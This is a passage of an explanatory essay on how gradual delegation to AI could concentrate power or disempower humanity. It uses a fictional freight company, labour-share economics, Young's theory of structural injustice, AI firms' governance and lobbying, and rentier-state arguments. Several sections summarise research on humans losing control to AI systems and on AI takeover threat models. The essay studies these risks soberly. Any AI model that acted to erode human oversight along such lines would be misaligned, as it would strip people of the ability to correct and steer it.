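# Early winners and the gradual disempowerment of humanity by AI

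## How delegation to AI can shift power, and what structural injustice means

Gradual delegation is the step-by-step transfer of work and decisions from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, without a sudden seizure of power. People who own, sell or first adopt these systems can pull ahead of everyone else. Some writers expect them to keep their lead and hold power over the rest. Others expect them to lose that lead in turn, until no human group steers the economy or the state. An invented example shows how the same start could lead to either outcome.

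### A freight company in three stages

A fictional freight company runs 300 trucks and employs forty people to quote prices and plan routes. Its owners buy an AI system that does both jobs. The system answers customers in seconds and finds return loads for trucks that used to drive home empty, so the company can undercut its rivals on most routes. Within a year, the company has taken a fifth of their customers. The owners are richer and shippers pay less. The forty employees still have jobs, but they now check the system's work instead of doing their own.

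Rivals that keep their human planners have to quote higher prices and lose work, so they buy similar systems and dismiss their planners. As its lead shrinks, the first company dismisses its own planners too. Drivers are also worse off, because every company's system now offers about the same low rate for a given run, and a driver who turns it down can't get a better one elsewhere.

Some years later the systems also choose where to build depots, when to borrow and which contracts to take, and they agree on most of these decisions with the AI systems of shippers and banks. The owners are receiving their highest dividends ever, but each quarter they approve a plan that no employee can judge or write an alternative to. When they once refused to sign, the company lost two large contracts within the month, and they signed the next version without reading it.

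Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the competitive pressure in this story to work across the whole economy. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind companies that cede control, and might eventually be unable to compete at all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that each handover of a decision may be reasonable, because the system seems more capable or more reliable, but that together the handovers erode people's means of challenging decisions and changing course.

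They also warn against reading too much into delegation itself. People lose nothing by delegating as long as they can still overrule, replace or reform the arrangement. The freight owners, by contrast, have kept formal authority, the legal right to decide, but lost effective control, the actual ability to determine what happens. This loss may not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way back remains, and the owners could perhaps hire planners again, at a price, if enough people still knew the trade.

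In the first stage, these owners are early winners, meaning people, firms or states that gain power over others early in the process, whether or not they later keep it. One reason to expect such winners is that people will probably compete with other people who work in teams with AI before they compete with autonomous AI systems, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use the language models behind chatbots. The firm that sold the freight system may be a winner too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent imagined people handing key decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, which would increase those companies' influence over everyone else. This is one person's worry, not a result of the survey.

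### Wealth, power over people and power to steer

By the third stage, the owners have more money than ever but less say. The word "power" tends to blur this difference because it has at least two senses. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power-over, the ability to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales calls power over others domination when it is illegitimate. A decent basketball coach, for example, has power over the team without dominating it. Domination always has a loser, but one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing out. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do more as a result, and so can the patients.

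In the first stage of the freight story, the owners gain mostly power-to, and shippers gain a little too. Rivals lose because the number of customers is limited. In the second stage, the owners also gain power over people, because the drivers have to take whatever rate the system offers. In the third stage, the drivers still have to take that rate, but the owners have lost the power to steer the company.

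Wealth always brings some power, though. Money helps with nearly any goal, so Bales counts getting it as one way of getting power. The freight owners can still spend their dividends on newspapers and election campaigns, so the example of one company can't show that they are powerless in general. For that, humans would also have to lose control of the things the owners' money buys.

Owners could lose control of a company even while the profits keep coming. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. On this account, control requires the ability to change one's goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinate parts whose own goals fit the larger one. Owners who want only dividends may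 seem to meet these requirements. But suppose they decide to serve remote villages at a loss. They can write down the new goal, but the loop fails at sensing because they cannot tell whether next quarter's plan serves it.

Control in this sense also has levels and always belongs to someone in particular. Owners who no longer choose routes may still control the company, and drivers may lose control of their working lives long before the owners lose anything. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. The third stage therefore does not require an AI system that has control or seeks it.

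### Power for a few, or for nobody

In power concentration, a small group of humans holds most power and other humans hold little. In universal disempowerment, no human group, rich or poor, can steer the main systems of society. The path to either outcome looks much the same to most people. For example, a planner who has lost a job may not care whether company executives understand the decisions they approve.

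Still, the outcomes differ. Bales calls humanity "disenfranchised" to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. A world ruled by one dictator would be dreadful, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be deciding. Bales is concerned with AI systems that seize power, but the definition applies equally if humans gradually give up their influence. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. They observe that debate about AI and the economy often concerns power concentrating in a few human hands, and they want it to also consider that power could pass to AI systems at the expense of humans generally. In their usage, people are disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

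Disempowerment can be relative, where people lose their share of influence but still live well, or absolute, where they can no longer secure even basic needs. In the relative version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the share of national income paid for human work falls towards zero, and people live on investments, government transfers or a basic income. AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. The economy grows rapidly, and the prosperity may hide people's loss of influence. In the absolute version, AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, or markets stop supplying goods that only humans need and that take many resources to make. Some necessities could become unobtainable even while entertainment was plentiful.

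The freight owners have at most lost power relative to others. Their former planners could be relatively or absolutely disempowered, depending on what income they have found. Similarly, a small group could rule a society whose people are comfortable or starving, and humanity could lose control of events while living well or in poverty. Rising living standards are therefore good evidence against absolute disempowerment but hardly any evidence against relative disempowerment.

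### Young's definition and the case of Sandy

Nobody in the freight story cheats. The owners buy a legal product, their rivals follow to survive, and shippers take the best price. Yet the planners and drivers end up worse off, and many people would feel that this is unfair. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of how an outcome can be unfair even when nobody cheats.

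*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) opens with the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her building to convert it into condominiums. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her, but the few apartments near the mall are very expensive. The ones she can afford are a long bus ride away, so she puts her savings into a down payment on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work. She then learns that the landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords usually do. She doesn't have the money and now faces homelessness.

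Young holds that Sandy suffers an injustice that neither a personal failing nor bad luck explains. Sandy has a steady job and plays by the rules, and the shortage of decent cheap housing is a predictable result of how the city's markets and planning offices normally work. There is no identifiable culprit either. Someone who buys a renovated condominium may well know that such purchases help push poorer tenants out, but nobody can say that this particular purchase made Sandy's landlord sell.

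*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) defines structural injustice as existing when the combined actions of people within institutions place large categories of people "under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of what they need to develop and use their abilities. Sandy is in this position. The same actions also "enable others to dominate or give them access to an abundance of resources". Here, those others are the developer, the condominium buyers and the landlords who can ask for three months' rent in advance. Young distinguishes this kind of wrong from the misdeeds of an individual and from deliberate repression by a state.

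The second stage of the freight story fits both halves fairly well. Planners and drivers are under threat, and the process that threatens them enriches owners and saves shippers money. It also fits Young's observation that the stronger parties are constrained too. In the global clothing trade, her main example in 2005, small subcontractors often run factories close to insolvency, under heavy pressure from the firms above them to deliver cheaply. The freight rivals are in much the same position, because they harm their planners by copying the first company but would go out of business if they didn't.

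However, an outcome can fit this pattern without being unjust. Himmelreich and Lim stress in *AI and Structural Injustice* that the concept of structural injustice combines a structural explanation with a theory of justice. If the dismissed planners had all moved into equally good jobs, competition would still explain their dismissal, but few would call it unjust. The paper's main example is a hospital algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting medical spending. American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who should have had the help. The spending gap explains this outcome, but a theory of justice is needed to show that it is unjust.

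*State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, objects that Young pays little attention to the law, and that particular rules on eviction and welfare may be a major cause of a predicament like Sandy's. The essay's counterpart to Sandy is Toni, a care worker who wants to leave insecure agency work but would lose her benefits unless she applied for more of it. The objection seems right, and it also applies to freight. Every company acted lawfully, but the law on dismissals or on drivers' contracts may still have been bad.

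### The factual question and the moral question

If the early winners keep their power, the freight story more or less stops at its second stage, and gradual delegation ends in power concentration. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people could lose their influence. But it sees little reason why the few who run the leading states and AI companies should lose theirs, provided that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what the people they serve want. Kulveit and colleagues think the pressure to delegate reaches these leaders too, because decision-makers at every level have reason to reduce human involvement, and those who resist eventually give way to those who do not. This disagreement is about facts, mostly facts about the future.

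The moral question is whether one theory of injustice can cover the whole path. The freight story gives some reason to think it can. The same competition that put the planners out of work later left the owners signing plans they could not judge, and nobody could name the day one process ended and another began. Young calls such a result "counter-finality", a term she borrows from Jean-Paul Sartre for a collective outcome that no one intends and that may run against the best intentions of the people who produce it.

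But if the shippers and the banks are also approving plans they cannot judge, it is no longer clear who belongs in the second half of Young's definition, the people whom social arrangements enable. Some theorists do not require that anyone gain. Browne and McKeown (2024), in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, attribute to Jonathan Wolff an account that requires a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust. Jade Schiff, in the same volume, keeps Young's pairing of people who are deprived with people who are enabled. On a definition like Schiff's, a world in which every human group had lost its power might be a catastrophe but not a structural injustice.

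## How owners of capital and early adopters gain, and who loses

People who gain are easy to find in the early stages of delegation. The freight owners in the opening example gained because they owned a company that could now do the same business with fewer hours of human work, and because they had bought the system before their rivals did. One of these advantages may outlast the other.

### Why income can move from wages to assets

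Economists split national income into a labour share, paid to people for their work, and a capital share, paid to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings and software. In rich countries the capital share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, according to Trammell and Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They think this is because workers and machines need each other. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as hammers become more plentiful, each one earns less and hands become more valuable.

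A freight company with 300 trucks earns nothing from a 301st until somebody drives it. When every company is buying trucks, they compete for drivers, and part of what the trucks earn goes to drivers' pay. Labour is then a bottleneck, because output can't grow much without more of it. Self-driving trucks remove the bottleneck. The 301st truck now earns about as much as the 300th, and no company will pay a driver more than the self-driving equipment costs. The income from extra trucks goes to their owners.

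AI could be enormously productive without having this effect, as long as some necessary work still needs people. Suppose routing, pricing and driving become nearly free, but a person still has to unload each truck. Companies would send more freight and spend most of the money on unloading. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could even rise in such a world. They also cite Knoblach and colleagues' review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the United States. That is good evidence about past machines, but none of them could do most of the jobs people do.

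Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital only when machines are plentiful and can supply a close substitute for almost everything people produce. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but their pay would be a tiny share of total income. Trammell and Patel argue that wealth would then concentrate among the heirs of those who were richest at the start.

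### Wages that rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how wages could collapse well before machines can do everything. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a human can. The model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, roughly the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The economy in the model needs every kind of task, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

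With the values that Korinek and Suh choose, output while labour is scarce comes to

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and A is general productivity. They start with Φ = 0.608, K = 4.6, L = 1 and A = 0.5, which gives workers about 66% of income. The wage is whatever one more unit of labour would add to output, about 1.40 at the start.

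Suppose first that nobody invests, so K stays at 4.6 while Φ rises. By the time machines can do 82% of tasks, output has grown by 31%, but the wage has fallen to 0.50 and labour's share of income to 18%. People who lose their old tasks look for work in the tasks that remain, and eventually there are more than enough workers for those tasks. From that point, one more worker adds no more output than one more machine would, so the tasks that still need a human, nearly a fifth of the total, no longer protect anyone's pay.

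Investment counters the downward pressure that automation puts on wages. As the economy grows, people save part of the extra income and build more machines, which makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without ever finishing | Wages rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
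| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of human tasks remains | Wages collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline scenario, workers also gain at first. For some years AI makes the economy more productive and raises their pay, and workers cannot tell from these raises that their pay will later fall. In an extension of the model where workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while most workers' labour loses value.

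The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. If human tasks never run out, the same values imply that faster automation raises wage growth until machines are taking over 9% of the remaining human tasks a year. Beyond that rate, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse. Between 9% and 18%, the labour share climbs towards 100% in the long run, because machines are plentiful and the few remaining human tasks limit output. To predict pay, we therefore need to know how quickly companies can build the machines and whether any necessary tasks will stay human, as well as whether AI will soon do most tasks.

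These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Korinek and Suh took the 5- and 20-year timelines from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. More importantly, their basic model has a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse in the baseline scenario, this household hardly needs them, because it still owns all the capital in an economy that grows 18% a year. Most real households don't own enough capital to get by without wages.

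### Who owns the assets

In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public company shares held by households, according to Trammell and Patel. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. About 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022.

More recent figures are similar. The top 10% own 88% of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026). Adding up the 2023 figures gives a higher share, 93%, but the two numbers may not cover the same holdings, so the difference is not evidence that ownership has spread. The richest 1% now hold 32.5% of all household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, and the poorer half hold 2.3%, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026).

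Many people with no shares own some other capital, usually a home, but a modest house is a poor way to profit from AI. Trammell and Patel point out that it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy, and that much of its value comes from being near other people. A freight planner who has paid off a mortgage still has somewhere to live after losing the job, which is worth a lot, but the house doesn't earn any more when the company needs fewer planners.

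Small savers also can't buy into every company that might gain. Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms, whose shares don't trade on a public market, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find these assets hard to value, and a company that explained them in public would give away some of their value. A large investor can send experts to assess them, but a saver with a few thousand dollars can't and so would pay less for the same share, which gives the company less reason to go public.

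The 19% figure covers non-financial companies of all kinds, not just AI start-ups. Small savers can still invest in private companies indirectly, by buying shares in public companies that own parts of them, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. But the fastest-growing young firms are typically private while they grow, and the gains from those years go mostly to founders, early employees and private investors.

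The money for data centres also increasingly comes from private sources. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that in 2026 the investment spending of five big technology companies will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. These companies now lease many buildings from other owners, including infrastructure funds and private equity investors, and private lenders supply some of the debt. Such investors may do very well, but they may also be left with half-empty buildings and outdated chips, since each site depends on a few tenants and the equipment ages quickly.

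### Pay, profits and share prices in 2026

American workers received 52.7% of the output of private business outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of the income of the whole economy. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

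Workers' pay can rise even as their share falls. Over the year to that quarter, hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7%, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. The average worker was a little better off, but because pay grew more slowly than output, this was a relative loss in the terms of the previous section. The average can also hide people who lost their jobs or took a pay cut.

Owners did better. After-tax profits rose 23% in a year, to $4.42 trillion, while the economy grew 6% before adjusting for inflation, according to an analysis by Shawn Tully of *Fortune* magazine, reported in *Record corporate profits* (Estrada, 2026). Profits were 13.37% of gross domestic product (GDP), about double their share between 1945 and 2003.

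Much of this change came before people used chatbots at work. Profits have averaged about 11% of GDP since 2010. Tully attributes the surge in profits since mid-2025 partly to seven large technology companies and spending on AI equipment, and partly to an energy windfall from the Iran war.

The part that does come from AI also seems to come mostly from building it, and less from replacing workers with it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare actual spending on data centres with the level implied by the 2015 to 2022 trend. The extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to American output, and found that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together with the rise in share prices,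 which encourages people to spend, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

Shareholders gained far more than these figures might suggest. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Most of this gain went to people who were already rich, because they own most of the shares. But share prices depend largely on expected future profits, and Furman's model implies that if those profits don't arrive, the economy will lose roughly what it gained, and faster than it gained it.

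The simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI. Furman thinks these gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly think that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly predates today's AI, and that effects on jobs look small and mixed so far. So although the record-low labour share is what one would expect if AI were moving income from workers to owners, it is weak evidence that AI has caused much of the shift yet.

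Shareholders do not get all the benefits, either. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) rejects the idea that the boom serves only oligarchs. Smith compares AI to the internet, which let companies reorganise their supply chains and brought large gains to online shoppers. Customers may gain from AI in the same way without owning shares, as the shippers in the freight story did.

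### How early adopters pull ahead

A company that adopts AI early gains first from lower costs. Suppose a freight run costs every company $1,000, and an AI system cuts this to $900. The first company to buy the system can charge $950 and still make a $50 profit. A rival without it would lose $50 on every run at that price, so it must give up customers or buy the system too.

The possible savings are large in some kinds of work. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, cite a 2023 study by Peng and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote code 55.8% faster. That study tested an early tool on one kind of work, and current AI systems can do far more by themselves. But faster work saves a company money only if the company takes on more work or pays for fewer hours.

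Experience is a second advantage. After a year with the system, the freight company's staff know which quotes to check and which customers dislike automated replies. A rival can buy the same software in an afternoon but still has to learn these things. Carollo and colleagues expect productivity to improve as workers and companies get better at using AI, which suggests most of this learning is still to come.

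As of mid-2026, most American companies were using AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was growing quickly. Many companies could therefore still become early adopters, and there was little reason to assume the current winners would stay ahead, since most of their competitors had barely started.

The first people to lose out seem to be those employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Hazra and colleagues cite research by Demirci and colleagues on online job markets, where clients post individual jobs for freelancers. After ChatGPT arrived, weekly posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image-generating AI appeared.

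Comparing exposed work with manual work helps to rule out a general slump, which would have affected both. Fewer clients were offering exposed work to freelancers, but the results are based on job posts, so they don't show who ended up doing the work or what happened to the freelancers. Some clients may have given the work to their own employees, who could now do it with AI, and some freelancers may have found other jobs. The results also date from the first wave of chatbots.

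Something similar may be happening to young workers. Carollo and colleagues find evidence that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but no clear effect on overall employment. One likely reason is that a company can eliminate junior jobs by not filling them. The easiest saving for the company in the freight story would have been to keep its forty planners and never train another one. Nobody would have appeared in the statistics as having lost a job.

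It is harder to say whether skilled workers gain. Hazra and colleagues warn that AI may favour highly skilled workers and owners of capital while the pay of others stagnates. But they also argue that AI increases the supply of skills that used to be rare, which lowers the pay of people who have them. A senior planner who uses AI to run twice as many routes could earn more. But if a beginner with the same system can plan just as well, the beginner gains and the senior planner loses the extra pay that came with twenty years of experience. Hazra and colleagues argue for a position and do not measure which effect is larger.

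### How long a lead lasts

An early start becomes less valuable as AI gets cheaper, which is happening very quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues (2026) that better algorithms triple the efficiency of AI models each year. If prices fell at the same rate, a system that cost a freight company $90,000 a year would cost $10,000 two years later. A small company that couldn't afford it at first might then find it easy to afford.

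Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also make it harder for a few sellers to keep prices high. Few Americans used them in early 2026. Carollo and colleagues cite a March poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used such models, and business data with a similarly low figure. But open models' share was growing rapidly on services that let heavy users pick the cheapest option. If other users follow them, companies that pay for expensive models may not keep their edge for long.

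Falling prices help latecomers most when an older model is good enough, as it may be for route planning. It probably isn't good enough for negotiating a contract against another company's AI system, because it matters which company has the better system, and last year's model may do much worse against this year's. A company that can always afford the newest model could therefore stay ahead in such negotiations even as AI gets cheaper.

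In the freight example, once every company has the system, competition pushes the price of a run down from $950 towards $900. The first adopter's extra profit disappears and the shippers get the saving. But a company that went back to human planners would now lose $100 on each run. The pressure to keep using AI therefore continues after the first adopter's lead ends, and the planners don't get their jobs back.

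Competition erodes the advantage of owning capital less easily than it erodes a head start. If AI gets cheaper, more employers can use it in place of people, so the same fall in prices that ruins one owner's head start may benefit owners of capital in general. Particular assets can still lose their value. In Korinek and Suh's model, the owners of computing power may earn very high returns at first, but once there is enough of it, it earns no more than other capital. Something like this may be starting with computer chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, all big Nvidia customers, are developing their own alternatives to its expensive chips, and Tully names such competition as one reason today's profits might not last.

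Workers may also check these gains by demanding a larger share. Estrada reports that the investment manager Rob Arnott expects political and economic pressure for this to build whenever profits far outpace wages. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's Analytics, thinks the profit share has permanently risen, partly because workers have lost bargaining power. If Zandi is right about bargaining power, the pressure Arnott expects would have to be mainly political, since workers gain little by threatening to leave when employers can replace them cheaply.

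## How AI companies and governments gain, and who loses

Workers who have lost bargaining power with their employers can still ask their government to tax or regulate the winners. Whether the government does so depends on which groups it needs or fears. AI companies are becoming harder for governments to ignore, and governments are also starting to gain power from AI.

### Models that others depend on

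When the freight company in the opening example handed its quotes and routes to an AI system, it began to depend on the system's supplier, which can raise the price, change the terms or withdraw the model. Any of these would be a nuisance in the first month, but could stop the company's trucks some years later, when the planners have left and the booking software works only with this model.

A supplier's power over its customers depends on what alternatives they have. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists only six leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Competition among six developers is enough to keep prices down for routine work, especially when customers can also download open-weight models, but it gives less protection to customers who always need the best model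 available.

A developer can also keep its best model to itself. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and a company that uses such a model privately has an ability nobody else can buy. The company might use it to find flaws in other people's software or a better way to train the next model. Better training matters most, because each improvement could speed up the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

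Ordinary adopters lose their lead when competitors buy the same system. A developer whose lead comes from an unreleased model is safer, although rivals can do similar research. But the developer can't withhold everything for long, because it needs revenue from customers to pay for its computers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion.

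### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

If a company becomes very powerful, it matters a great deal who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that Mowshowitz examined, sets out five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |
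| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | None |
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust has five seats, one of them empty, for trustees who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees can appoint and remove most of the directors, and this power does not expire.

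The founders' single share decides almost everything else that shareholders vote on, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Until then, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", as Anthropic warns in the filing.

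This structure separates power from wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg points out that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. The freight owners, by contrast, kept their dividends but lost their say.

Outside investors also lose some influence. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), before the planned listing the trust chose four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders chose two, and investors with a special class of stock chose one. Under the new rules, the founders can outvote everyone else on every seat the trust doesn't choose.

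Anthropic's trust has a majority on the board, but Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust would fully control the company only after enough founders had left. The founders would need employees' support to overrule the trust, which would give employees some leverage, at least while Anthropic still needs them to do the research.

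OpenAI's structure looks simpler. A nonprofit foundation controls the business, according to the company's *Built to benefit everyone*. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the nonprofit alone could appoint and remove the business's directors. She also secured a commitment that a safety committee at the nonprofit could halt the release of a model. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security.

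Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its business as virtually identical, and their members as largely deferring to Sam Altman, the chief executive. A foundation can hardly act as an independent check on a business if its directors are overseeing themselves. Anthropic has kept its trustees more separate from its managers, but has also given its founders a lasting vote of their own.

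OpenAI has also filed to sell shares to the public. In a post alongside the filing, Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). But wide access to AI tools wouldn't by itself give users any say in how OpenAI develops them.

### Lobbying and election spending

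OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

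These sums are small for the companies, which could spend far more if they thought it would help. The $7.5 million is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. But the companies don't all want the same laws. POGO notes that some favour more oversight, and several AI leaders have publicly called for slower development.

Their election spending shows the same split. Most of it goes through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave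 $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". She also lost.

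So money alone did not decide the result. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then the networks had largely stopped trying to win close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and that the biggest network was spending mostly on safe seats. Money given to a candidate who is going to win anyway can't change who sits in Congress, but it may still buy goodwill. We can learn little from election results about that goodwill, or about what lobbyists achieve afterwards when members of Congress write the details of a bill.

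### How a state comes to need its citizens less

Companies can try to persuade a government to ignore its citizens. Another worry is that the government might stop needing its citizens. Political scientists have long made this argument about rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work.

A government that gets $80 of every $100 from taxes on wages has a selfish reason to build schools, keep people healthy and stop officials from robbing businesses, because people who are ill, badly taught or afraid earn less and pay less tax. Citizens can also threaten it by striking or refusing to pay. If oil brings in $80 instead and wages only $5, the government can let the schools decay without losing much revenue, and a general strike outside the oil fields costs it little. It may still run good schools because its leaders care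 about children or want to win elections, but it has lost the financial reason to do so.

AI could have the same effect by moving income from wages to capital. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from Korinek and Lockwood (2025) for the most that a state can raise by taxing work, as a share of the whole economy:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable income from work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the state can raise at most 46% of GDP by taxing work when the capital share is 40%. The limit falls to 9.5% at a capital share of 90%, and to about 1% at 99%. If people are living on government payments, taxing what they buy instead mostly takes back money the government has just handed out.

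Rulers depend on soldiers as well as taxpayers, and troops ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. Trammell and Patel report the old fear that a state or ruling elite with a robotic army could put down a revolution without any popular support. They also describe an argument that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organise. If AI takes away that economic power, workers may lose political power too.

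Drago and Laine (2025) call the AI version *The Intelligence Curse*, after the "resource curse" that economists attribute to oil. They argue that once AI can do most work, powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. This applies to companies as well as states. The freight company that stopped training junior planners, for example, no longer needed their skills.

### How well the oil comparison holds up

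*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. But oil states may differ from other states in ways that such comparisons miss. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

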